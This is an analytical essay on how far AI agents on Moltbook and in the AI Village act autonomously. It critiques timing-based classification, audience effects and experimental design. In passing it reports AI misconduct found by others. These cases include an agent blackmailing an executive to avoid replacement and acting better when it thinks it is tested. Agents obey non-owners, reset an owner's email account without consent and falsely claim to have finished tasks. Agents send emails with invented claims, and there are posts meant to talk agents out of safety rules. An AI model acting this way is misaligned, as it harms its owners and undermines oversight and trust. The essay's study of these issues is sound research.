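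*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on Moltbook, so those screenshots weren't evidence about agents.

The security company Wiz discovered that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database held access keys for 1.5 million agents, with about 17,000 people behind them, or roughly 88 agents per person. 404 Media also reported that the flaw let anyone take over an agent and post as it. Wiz's Gal Nagli could edit existing posts, according to Fortune (2026). In an earlier Fortune article, he says Moltbook had no way to check whether an agent was an AI or "just a human with a script".

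The flaw means that people could have written any of the posts, but it doesn't show how many they wrote. The number of owners doesn't show this either, because someone with 88 agents might direct each of them closely or not at all.

Moltbook went offline, fixed the flaw and replaced every access key. On 10 March, Meta announced that it was buying the site (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). A Meta executive quoted in The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* praised Moltbook's registry, in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". A week later, Meta reportedly cancelled all the keys again and required human verification to renew them, though the source is only a social media post reproduced in the blog entry *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (2026).

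The site is still running, and on 1 October it listed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000, or about 7%, were verified and linked to a person, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). In a sample of about 24,500 posts that Exame analysed, ten accounts wrote 52% of those from June to September, up from 6% for the ten most active accounts in the early weeks. Agents may now have to pass a "reverse captcha", a test meant to prove that they are machines, but a person can set up a program that passes it and publishes whatever that person wants.

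### Posting on a timer

Ning Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to separate autonomous agents from directed ones by looking at when they posted. OpenClaw wakes each agent on a timer, called a heartbeat. In its early weeks, Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits. On each visit, the agent reads the site and decides whether to post. Li reasons that an agent left alone will post at regular intervals, and that an owner's prompts at odd times will disrupt this pattern.

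Li measures regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, the coefficient is 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also have a mean of four hours, but their standard deviation is 5.2 hours, so the coefficient is 1.3. Li classifies an agent as autonomous if its coefficient is below 0.5, human-influenced if it is above 1, and mixed if it is in between.

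The data cover 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Li could classify only the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times. Of these, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. The other 82% of agents posted too rarely to classify, and Li acknowledges that they may differ from those that were classified.

### How regular is an autonomous agent?

An agent that decides for itself will sometimes decide not to post. Suppose it posts with probability p each time it wakes, independently of what it did before. The average gap between posts is then 1/p wakings, with a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so the coefficient of variation is

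√(1 − p)

The coefficient falls below 0.5 only if p is above 0.75, so Li's test classes an agent as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its visits. An agent that posts on half its visits has a coefficient of about 0.71 and counts as mixed, even if its owner hasn't touched it since installing it.

Skipping visits at random can't push the coefficient above 1 in the long run, but ordinary technical events can. *Autoreflection* (2026), which replies directly to Li, lists several reasons an agent might act off schedule: another account mentioned it, the site made it wait and retry, its owner's laptop shut down, or its owner ran out of tokens.

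The biggest interruption of this kind was the shutdown after the security breach, which affected every agent on Moltbook and, according to Li, lasted 44 hours. An agent that posts exactly every four hours would have one 48-hour gap because of the shutdown. With twenty normal gaps, its mean gap would be 6.1 hours and the standard deviation 9.4, so the coefficient would be about 1.5. The agent would need 96 normal gaps to get back below 1, which would take 16 days, but the data cover only 14. Any agent on this schedule that posted both before and after the shutdown, and often enough to classify, would therefore count as human-influenced.

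Leaving out the gap that spans the shutdown would avoid this. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but mentions no adjustment for the shutdown. Unless the code makes one, some of the 54.8% are probably agents whose activity was regular apart from the shutdown. Li's other results are consistent with this. In two shorter windows after the restart, which can't contain the shutdown gap, 47.9% and 39.3% of active authors counted as autonomous. The shutdown may not explain the whole difference from 15.3%, because many of these agents were new and a short window leaves less time for irregularities to appear.

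Short histories can cause the opposite error. If someone posts five times at random moments, the four gaps between posts have a 13% to 20% chance of looking regular enough to count as autonomous, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. Li classified about the same share of agents as autonomous. Many agents posted far more than five times, so chance doesn't explain the whole group, but a classification based on four gaps is weak evidence.

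An earlier version of the paper, dated 7 February, classified agents with as few as three posts. With three posts, a random poster has a 35% to 50% chance of looking autonomous. That version classified 26.5% of agents as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. Li attributes the later change in these figures to a longer observation period and to leaving comments out of the timing calculation. Raising the minimum to five posts probably contributed too.

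Accounts with irregular timing can also be obviously automated. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of its data and found 99 of them irregular by its own thresholds. But their median gaps between actions were under four minutes, and the most active had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person. This shows that irregular timing is weak evidence of a human operator, although it doesn't directly test Li's classification because it counts comments as well as posts.

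Regular timing is good evidence that software is sending the posts. *Autoreflection* says it can be "dispositive", and describes three early agents whose activity, in its view, no person could plausibly have sustained. But an account can post automatically without being autonomous. Exame found three accounts that posted very regularly, about every three minutes, and points out that their operators could still have chosen the subjects. A person could even write a week's posts in advance and schedule them, and Li's test would count that account as autonomous.

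### The shutdown as a check

Li could not check the timing test against posts known to be autonomous or prompted. In the first version, the agents' writing and data about their owners seemed to support the test instead. Agents that posted at irregular intervals scored higher on markers such as promotional language, and more of them had owners with no followers on X (28.5% of the most irregular group, compared with 18.3% of the most regular).

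In the 12 February version, which uses more data, neither the content markers nor the ownership markers were significantly associated with timing. Li now argues that they measure different kinds of human involvement. This is possible, since an owner can have an agent advertise something every four hours. But Li had treated agreement between the markers as confirmation, so the disagreement should count against the test, and it leaves the shutdown as the main evidence for it.

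Li reports that 87.7% of authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first. The 36.9% matches the first version of the paper, but the new overall figure is 54.8%, which reduces the difference from 51 percentage points to 33.

A more serious problem is that the shutdown itself can make an agent look irregular. An agent that posted before the shutdown and came straight back has a very long gap in its history, which can put it above 1. Agents that joined later or never came back have no such gap, so the early returners would look unusually irregular even if nobody had prompted them. A better check would leave out the shutdown gap and compare agents that returned early with agents that returned late.

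The order in which agents returned after the shutdown is weak evidence of who wrote their posts. Moltbook had cancelled every key, so every returning agent needed a person to reconnect it, and the order mostly shows which owners were paying attention. Attentive owners may well prompt their agents more often, but the shutdown doesn't test that assumption. Li also gives conflicting accounts of the return, writing in one passage that human-influenced agents came back first and in another that heartbeat-driven agents needed no reconfiguration and "resumed posting before human operators re-engaged".

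The date of the restart is also in some doubt. Li dates the shutdown from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours, not 44. A restart at 13:25 on 2 February would give 43 hours and 50 minutes, and Li's data include 101 comments from four accounts on that day. If the site came back on 2 February, the "first six hours" in Li's analysis began a full day late, and nobody can use them to tell who returned first.

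Li says the project took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools, and warns in an author's note that errors may remain. The errors make 15.3% and 54.8% unreliable as estimates of how much of Moltbook was autonomous or human-directed, but they don't show that the agents were autonomous.

### Six viral episodes

Li also traced six subjects that had made Moltbook famous. For each, Li searched for keywords, found the first matching post, looked up its author's timing class and compared how common the subject was before the breach and after the restart.

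| Subject | Timing of the first author | Fall in share after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

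Li stresses that none of the six viral subjects began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the first authors could be classified, and 15.3% of all classifiable agents counted as autonomous. If those four were a random sample of classifiable agents, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none would be autonomous and about a 39% chance that at least three would be irregular. So the first authors' timing doesn't distinguish the viral subjects from other subjects on the site.

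Keyword searches can also find the wrong starting point. The first match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which doesn't sound like the start of a viral claim to be conscious. The keywords for hostility included "humans are", which would also match "humans are kind". The search works better for Crustafarianism, because the first match announced that the Church of Molt was open and had 63 seats left for prophets. Li thinks the post's absurd humour points to a human author, and it may, although language models can also write absurd humour.

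The fall after the restart is also hard to interpret. Li treats a fall of more than half as a sign that people had been keeping a subject going, and uses this to attribute the hostile posts to people. But "my human" posts fell by more than consciousness posts did, which Li attributes to a temporary disruption to Moltbook's own suggestions. People and agents may also have moved on to other subjects. In Exame's sample, words related to consciousness appeared in 5.4% of early posts and 1.1% of posts from June to September.

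Such estimates depend heavily on the choice of keywords. Exame found references to Crustafarianism in 16.7% of its early posts, while Li found them in about 0.5% of posts from before the breach.

Other evidence suggests that people directed many posts. TechRadar describes a CNBC report which found that each post seemed to follow explicit human direction. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and infer that people were running most agents interactively. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) repeats this inference and cites their work, so it isn't independent support. But a daily rhythm would also appear if agents ran unattended on laptops that people closed at night. Half of all first comments arrived within 16 seconds of the post, which is too fast for most people to read it, tell an agent what to say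 and wait for the result. People may have prompted many of the posts while software produced most of the replies.

So none of the six episodes is reliable evidence of what agents do spontaneously, because nobody can rule out a human author. Li's stronger claim, that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", may be true, but the paper doesn't establish it.

### Institutions in nine days

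*Agents in the Wild* describes the same site very differently. It covers 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 28 January to 5 February. Zhang, Mei and colleagues report that agents spontaneously developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days. They describe a phase of tribal bonding, followed by institution building and, from the fifth day, a "stable society".

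Zhang, Mei and colleagues detected these institutions by counting keywords. Governance had 99,952 mentions and economy 99,379. But agents can mention governance without governing anything. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about governments and religions, and, as they acknowledge, the agents may only have been reproducing patterns from it. Crustafarianism, the researchers' best example of a religion, had 153 posts and 51 subscribers.

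Their other findings make a society seem even less likely. Nearly 89% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. About half of all comments were exact copies of other comments, and one text appeared 10,637 times. Almost half of the communities became inactive within an hour of their creation. The researchers call this the "illusion of sociality", which seems to describe their data better than the emergent society they also report.

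A few operators may have produced much of the activity. In this dataset, the accounts WinWard, EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan wrote about 28% of all comments. Li, who found the same four accounts, dates nearly all their comments to 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, and Li concludes that one person controlled all four. Li admits that their comments were more varied than typical accounts' comments, which is evidence against a single operator, though one person could have used many different prompts. Whether or not one person controlled them, the "stable society" phase includes the day these accounts flooded the site.

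The votes look unreliable too. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that posts containing attacks, such as attempts to talk agents out of their safety rules, scored about six times as high as normal posts, and they argue that Moltbook's ranking amplified harmful content. Somebody probably inflated the highest of these scores. The three most popular attack posts, two of them by SlimeZone and EnronEnjoyer, had more than 700,000 points each on a site where about 27,000 agents had posted. Another agent had published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. The researchers appear to have counted their four top-scoring posts as attacks. If so, those four received more than half of all the points for attack posts.

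Later papers differ in how they treat human involvement. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), last revised in October, analyses more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents on a platform it describes as "exclusively populated by AI agents". It finds that activity and popularity follow many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities. If people wrote or prompted many of the posts, some of that similarity is unsurprising. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* didn't check whether accounts were non-human, so it limits its conclusions to text that looks as if an agent wrote it.

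### How much 1.5 million agents can tell us

Large numbers of agents made Moltbook look like a huge experiment, but, like Ante's registrations, they overstate the number of independent systems. Statisticians have the same problem when they survey several people in each household. If there are N agents, with m per owner, and r is the correlation between two agents with the same owner, then for estimating an average the sample is worth

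N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent agents. Nobody has measured r on Moltbook. If it were 0.5, the 1.5 million agents would be worth 1,500,000 / (1 + 87 × 0.5), or about 34,000. Adding more agents would barely help. Even if each owner had a million of them, the sample would still be worth only about 34,000, because the number of owners sets the limit.

This assumes that every owner has 88 agents. In the worst case, one owner would have nearly all the agents and the other 16,999 would have one each. With the same correlation, an average over all the agents would then be about as informative as two independent observations, because the average would almost entirely reflect one person's choices. Moltbook was probably somewhere in between. Li notes that registration had no rate limit, so one person with a simple script could create as many agents as they liked.

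The ratio of 88 may also exaggerate the problem for research on posts, since many registered agents never posted. Li found 18,651 different owner accounts. If they owned all 55,932 agents in the data, they owned three each on average, and a correlation of 0.5 between agents with the same owner would reduce the effective sample to about 28,000.

Some fleets are easy to see. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found 136 agent names that had together posted the same code for creating cryptocurrency tokens 2,411 times, and another family of 141 names that differed only in their numbers. They found at least one sign of coordination in 13.7% of agents. This figure could be too high, because one of the signs was an agent replying to itself, which doesn't require a second agent. It could also be too low, because an operator who gives agents unrelated names and varied prompts leaves few traces.

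Agents with different owners can be correlated too. Moltbook gave all of them the same instructions, which suggested topics such as "share something you helped your human with today". Before the breach, the phrase "my human" and its variants appeared in 17.2% of the content Li examined. Many of the agents may have used the phrase just because they were following these instructions, though an observer could have mistaken its wide use for a shared culture.

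### What an operator can do to a post

Whether human influence matters depends on the kind of influence and on the claim the data is used to support. An operator can configure an agent's persona, prompt a particular post or write the post by hand.

| What the operator does | Claim it undermines | What the post can still show |
|---|---|---|
| Configures a persona | The model brought up this subject by itself | How the agent behaves under those instructions |
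| Prompts one post | The agent decided to post | What the model writes when asked |
| Writes the post by hand | An AI wrote this | How people use the network |

Owners most often influence their agents by configuring a persona, because OpenClaw agents come with a file that describes their personality. Suppose an owner writes "you are a prophet of the Church of Molt" in that file and never looks at the agent again. The agent may preach every four hours for months, choose its own words and argue with other agents. That would be reasonable evidence that agents can keep up a role without supervision, but not that models are inclined towards religion. Li's timing test can't detect this kind of influence and would classify the agent as autonomous.

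A single prompt is a bigger problem for claims about initiative. If an owner types "write a manifesto against humanity" and the agent complies, the manifesto shows that the model will write one when asked, which may interest a developer who trained it to refuse. But the owner chose the subject and the moment, so the post doesn't show that the agent had become hostile. The timing test can sometimes detect such prompts if they come at irregular times and nothing else has disturbed the agent's schedule.

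Even a few posts written by people can skew how agents behave. If a person posts an invitation to join a new religion and fifty agents accept without prompting from their operators, the replies are still real agent behaviour. Researchers could use them to study how agents respond to strangers, but not whether agents invent religions. To tell the human posts from the agents' own, they would need records from the operators' machines of what triggered each post.

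Some findings matter whether a human or an agent wrote the posts. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like access keys in posts and comments from 101 agents. If the keys were real, strangers could have used them, whether an agent had leaked them by mistake or its owner had pasted them in.

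## How an audience changes agents' behaviour, as seen in the AI Village

Nobody can be sure which posts on Moltbook were prompted by people, but the AI Village's chat log shows who wrote each message. The Village's organisers have always chosen the models, but they have changed what the audience may do. For the first few months, anyone watching could message the agents, and since then viewers have mostly just watched. The agents ran a charity fundraiser in each period, but too much else changed between the two to isolate the audience's effect. The log does show how particular messages changed what agents did.

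### What viewers did in the chat

The early agents needed a lot of help with ordinary websites. In June 2025, AI Digest, the team that runs the Village, had four agents compete to run the most profitable online merchandise store. Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes trying to get past a button that seemed broken, until a viewer pointed out that its store name was too long. Viewers also solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, when Claude agents asked them to. These details come from AI Digest's summary, *Create your own merch store*. A Claude model writes these summaries, which carry a warning that they may contain inaccuracies.

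Viewers also distracted the agents. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that during the first fundraiser they got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make an Arkanoid game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to watch cat videos and Gemini 2.5 Pro to give maths lessons in Spanish. The organisers had to introduce chat moderation earlier than planned.

During the merchandise contest, some viewers posted fake market data claiming that squirrel merchandise was up 225%, that the Japanese government was subsidising bears and that goldfish had risen 9,872%. Gemini switched its designs to squirrels and then to bears, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet designed a squirrel shirt. Gemini never managed to list a product, so the fake data probably had little effect on its result. Another viewer suggested that Opus 4 play a "dark overlord", and it wrote in that style for days until Binksmith asked it to stop.

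AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* calls humans "both a blessing and a curse". It is clear even without a control group that the fake data caused the squirrel shirt. Whether the audience helped or hurt overall is much harder to judge, because that depends on what the agents would have done with their time without an audience.

The agents didn't always do what people told them. In *The AI Village*, a July 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, the host mentions that the agents had begun keeping track of which humans to trust. They also didn't always act on correct information. While they were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. All four agents searched for it for four days, although several people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

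### Why the organisers closed the chat

Binksmith explains that the first agents were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they made no progress without help. Once newer models could work alone, the organisers closed the chat so they could be confident that any strategy was the agents' own.

The exact date the chat closed to viewers is unclear. Binksmith says that viewers could write until August 2025, but Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, says that the chat closed midway through the merchandise contest, which ended in mid-July. An organiser described the closure as an experiment while it was going on, so the chat may have closed and reopened. Anyone comparing the agents' behaviour before and after would first need to establish when the chat was closed.

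After the chat closed to viewers, the agents recruited 39 participants for a study they had designed and gained 98 newsletter subscribers. Tekofsky calls these later achievements almost fully autonomous, but adds that viewers were often the agents' audience and customers. Viewers could no longer advise the agents in the chat, but they could still buy a shirt or subscribe.

The harness could also explain what agents do. To check whether theirs was holding the models back, the organisers added a second Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code. Over four months, they noticed no major difference between the two agents. This is reassuring, but the comparison was informal and involved only one agent in each harness. The agents also worked in the same Village, where one could benefit from the other's discoveries, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

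Outside agents can't join the Village. Binksmith's only explanation is that the current set-up doesn't allow it, though they are welcome to contact the Village's agents. There is also a good methodological reason to keep them out. The organisers supply every Village agent's computer, accounts and instructions, but they might not be able to see an outside agent's instructions. An outside agent could also pass on its operator's suggestions in the group chat, which would undo much of the benefit of closing the chat to viewers.

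### Two fundraisers

The Village's first goal, in April 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, or $1,984 in total. When the organisers set the same goal again on 2 April 2026, the agents raised $510 from 17 donors (AI Digest, *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, 2026), about 74% less than the first time.

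The organisers tried to make the second fundraiser comparable to the first by starting with a small team and leaving out the Village's other agents. But the two fundraisers still differed in several ways besides the chat.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers in the chat | Yes | No |
| Running time | 66 hours | 93 hours |
| Models | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 at first; three replaced during the run | Newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models; two more joined near the end |
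| Charity | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Main audience for promotion | People, especially on Twitter | Other AI agents |
| Writing to strangers | No approval needed | Restricted; approval tool added on 14 April |
| Novelty | First fundraiser of its kind | A repeat, when many people used agents at work |

Some of these differences should have helped the second team, which had more capable models and about 40% more time. Because of the extra time, the amount raised per hour fell by about 82%, more than the total did. Other differences probably hurt the team. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, explains that the agents had spent the previous week talking to agents outside the Village and then aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, which are unlikely to donate. Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a blogging platform for agents,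 and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. On Twitter, GPT-5.4 gained barely 10 followers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds in 2025.

If C is the effect of closing the chat and E is the combined effect of everything else, all we know is that

C + E = 510 − 1,984 = −$1,474

The two totals don't show how much difference closing the chat made. If the other changes alone would have lowered the total by $1,474, closing the chat had no effect. If better models and more time would instead have raised the total by $500, closing the chat lowered it by $1,974.

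Tekofsky, who works on the project, thinks the main reason for the fall is that people were less excited to follow the agents, partly because they could no longer join in and partly because the idea was less novel. Her explanation is plausible, but even an exact count of viewers in both years wouldn't confirm it. Closing the chat may have driven viewers away, and fewer viewers would mean fewer donations. Comparing only periods with equal numbers of viewers would therefore remove part of the effect of closing the chat, while ignoring the number of viewers would wrongly attribute to the closure the effect of people losing interest in AI fundraisers.

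Chance could also have made a large difference. The 17 donors gave an average of $30, and a single donation of $1,474 would have closed the gap. With one fundraiser under each rule, we can't tell how much the total would vary if the same agents tried again.

Another pair of goals suggests that the chat matters less. In June 2025, with viewers in the chat, the agents organised an event that drew 23 people to a San Francisco park. A year later, the organisers set a similar goal and put an experienced event organiser, Larissa Schiavo, in the group chat for a week with $1,000 to spend. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) reports that more than 70 people signed up but only 15 came. Turnout fell even though the agents had better models and professional help. However, the second team had only a week to prepare, compared with about a month for the first, so this is weak evidence too.

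The first fundraiser also influenced the second one directly. The organisers' opening message in 2026 told the agents that they were repeating the previous year's goal. The agents found a figure of $232 on one of the old donation pages, mistook it for the total and celebrated when they passed it. On 14 April, an organiser told them that the real figure was $1,984. They had raised $300 in the 12 days before that, and they raised another $210 in the remaining 10 days. Donations didn't visibly speed up after the target rose, but the target's effect is also unclear, because the approval tool arrived on the same day and a bug lost all of that day's requests.

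When a public evaluation repeats a task, agents that can search the web may find a score to beat or a strategy to copy from the earlier run, and newer models may have been trained on accounts of it. Tekofsky points out that the first fundraiser run by AI agents can only happen once.

### The people who still influence the agents

The organisers still choose most of the goals, and Binksmith says they typically send between one and four other messages over a 20-hour week. They might explain a technical problem or redirect agents that have misread the goal, though they sometimes let such agents carry on to see what happens. During the second fundraiser, one organiser urged the agents to do something more creative than posting links, and they went on to make games, videos and a collaborative poem. Such a message can affect a whole week's work, so the number of messages is a poor measure of the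 organisers' influence.

The organisers also decide which strangers the agents may contact. An agent has to submit the recipient and text of any unsolicited message, and the organisers approve it only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. They had good reason to introduce this rule, because in late 2025 Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing invented claims about partnerships with charities or the popularity of a game. But the messages people receive are no longer a fair sample of what the agents would have sent without the rule, so a researcher measuring how often agents make false claims to strangers needs to count the rejected requests too.

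The chat was closed during the 2026 fundraiser, but outsiders could still advise the agents, who don't need approval to answer people who write first. One viewer, a supporter called Minuteandone, told GPT-5.4 that it could create a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. The same person reported broken links, suggested making a game and complained that an automatic thank-you letter was misleading. The agents acted on the advice each time.

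Many of the helpful outsiders are already interested in AI. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes volunteering to host the 2025 event after seeing a tweet from the agents. She was working with Eleos AI Research, a group that studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Most of the people who came were friends, colleagues or others interested in AI safety, and one had flown in from Texas. An ordinary events venue or a random San Francisco resident might not have answered the agents.

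Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that hosts many AI safety events, turned the agents down. Someone involved with the venue explained the refusal by arguing that sympathetic insiders were undermining the project, because the interesting question was whether agents could persuade people who had never heard of it. Holding the event at Lighthaven would have felt "more fake" than holding it at a mainstream venue. A Village organiser mostly agreed, and expected that agents would be less likely to approach Lighthaven once viewers couldn't suggest it. But the organiser added that asking sympathetic people for help is a sensible strategy, and that an agent that thought of it unprompted would show real skill.

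Both views have merit. If a viewer names the venue and its owner agrees out of curiosity, the booking is weak evidence of the agent's ability. If the agent identifies likely supporters by itself, their sympathy is one of the resources it has worked out how to use. The log can help separate these cases because it shows whether anyone in the chat mentioned the venue before the agent did.

### What a controlled test would need

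A test that opened the chat for an hour, closed it for an hour and compared what the agents achieved would fail for two reasons. First, all the agents in a room read the same chat, so a message to one reaches the others. This is spillover, a form of the interference described earlier. Second, the agents keep notes, so a message can affect what they do long after the chat closes, which statisticians call carry-over.

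In the AI Village, one email from an outsider changed what several agents wrote to strangers over a whole campaign. Kozobarich describes the case in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting*. The agents were promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International sent them a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this reply as evidence that their tool was useful and repeated it in later messages. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

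Carry-over can make a large effect look tiny. Suppose that an hour of open chat brings in an extra $10 in that hour, $9 in the next, $8.10 in the one after, and so on. If the chat were always open, these amounts would add up to an extra $100 an hour. If it opened every other hour, the open hours would bring in an extra $52.63 and the closed hours an extra $47.37, because they would still benefit from earlier messages. The experimenter would see a difference of $5.26 and miss about 95% of the effect. In general, if a share r of the effect survives each hour, switching hourly recovers only

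(1 − r) / (1 + r)

of the difference between a chat that is always open and one that is always closed.

Longer periods would help, especially if the experimenter discarded the hours just after each switch. In this example, the effect of a message would take 22 hours of running time to fall below a tenth of its original size. At 20 hours a week, that means discarding more than a week of data after every switch. Some effects may never fade. After organisers told the agents that a document they were looking for didn't exist, the agents treated the correction as gaslighting. In a history of the Village, one of them later called this a "formative moment".

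A better test would copy the whole Village, including the agents' notes, files and accounts, and choose at random which copies get an open chat. Spillover within a copy wouldn't matter, because the experimenter would compare whole copies. The organisers have done something similar on a small scale. In the original Village, agents competing to play the most games announced which ones they were winning at, and others took up the same games. Tekofsky reports that when the organisers reran the contest without a shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it found.

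Testing the effect of viewers on fundraising would take many more copies. Suppose that closed copies raise $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $500, and that opening the chat adds another $500. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter would need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 500² / 500² ≈ 16

copies of each kind. Binksmith puts the Village's running costs at about $10,000 a month, so a month with 32 copies would cost about $320,000. Copies with only four agents would be cheaper.

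Even then, the copies would have to share an audience. Thirty-two AI fundraisers would compete for the same donors, and 16 open chats might each get a sixteenth of the viewers that one would attract. The organisers could assign each visitor to one copy at random and stop the agents from finding the other copies online. This would measure the effect of a small audience fairly well, but a crowded chat might have a different effect.

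### When human contact is the subject

Removing people makes sense if the aim is to study what agents do by themselves, but not if it is to study how they deal with people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who first proposed the Village, argues in *My pitch for the AI Village* that one of its strengths is letting agents recruit humans to help them, as they can in real life but not in most benchmarks.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) went much further by inviting people to cause trouble. They ran six agents in OpenClaw, the harness that most Moltbook agents use. Each agent could receive messages from the owner who configured it and from non-owners, who had no authority over it. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and almost unlimited control of their own virtual machines. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to them by email and on Discord, a chat service. Some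 made ordinary requests, while others tried to trick or break the agents.

The 11 case studies include agents obeying non-owners, disclosing sensitive information and reporting that they had finished tasks when they hadn't. In one case, a non-owner told an agent a secret and then asked it to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after some discussion it reset its whole email account and lost access to its mail. The non-owner had approved the reset, but the agent's owner had never agreed to it.

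In another case, a non-owner persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory, but the non-owner could still edit the document. By adding new rules, the non-owner got the agent to try to shut down other agents and to remove people from the server. *Agents of Chaos* also reports that the agent shared the constitution with a second agent without being asked. Such carry-over and spillover were the main discovery here, but they would ruin a comparison between open and closed chat.

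Kozobarich describes a case from the study in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them. But they treated their agreement as independent confirmation, even though both had relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker could have compromised.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one clear example. They didn't try to estimate how often the failures happen, which would be hard when the participants were experts looking for weaknesses. They also didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice that its agents aren't meant for several users, so a careful owner would probably have fewer problems.

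The study is a poor guide to what agents do when left alone, because people prompted most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely used their scheduling tools to work independently, even when their owners told them to act autonomously. The study also can't show which model is safer. The four agents on one Discord server ran on Kimi K2.5 and the two on the other ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so the models interacted with different people and different agents. A study could test whether agents respect ownership by randomly sending the same requests from either an owner's account or a stranger's and comparing how often the agents comply.

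### Being watched without a message

People who only watch the Village send nothing to the agents, so the number of viewers doesn't itself change the agents' prompts. Silent viewers can affect an agent only through what it has read or inferred about them, or through the organisers, who might choose goals that are fun to watch. An agent that has read that it is on a public livestream might behave differently even if nobody is watching.

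Most of the relevant research is about whether models can recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) used 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both the model and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

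Models also seem to behave better when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The size of this gap is worrying, but the runs weren't randomly assigned to these two groups, and some may have contained details that made the model both more suspicious and less inclined to blackmail.

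Tekofsky reports that the Village's agents, too, increasingly assumed in late 2025 that they were in training or an evaluation, and Gemini 3 Pro gave the date as 31 December 2025 "in this simulation". Such remarks don't always show that an agent believes it is being tested. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 kept a list of discussions to avoid in order to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". The organisers traced this to an ordinary note about not wasting time on circular conversations. The note's wording had become more dramatic when the agent shortened its memory.

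These studies apply only loosely to livestreamed runs. A model that treats its situation as a test may act as though nothing real is at stake. A livestreamed agent emails real people and gets replies, so it may treat its situation as both real and public. It also runs for months, while the laboratory studies used short transcripts and invented scenarios. The blackmail result gives some reason to suspect that an agent will behave better in a public evaluation than in private, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the agent will raise more money.

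An audience doesn't prevent all misconduct. Viewers could read the Village agents' reasoning on the website, but when the organisers searched 109,000 summaries of that reasoning from 2025, they found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. There were no private runs for comparison, so nobody can say whether there would have been more cases without an audience.

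The agents' own explanations don't help much either. At the 2026 event, an attendee complained that everything felt generic. Claude Opus 4.8 replied that the agents had played it safe because they were "quietly terrified of failing live in front of real people". The agents may have been cautious, since they had prepared a lot of backup plans. But agents planning a private event might have prepared just as many backup plans, and language models readily produce a fitting explanation when asked.

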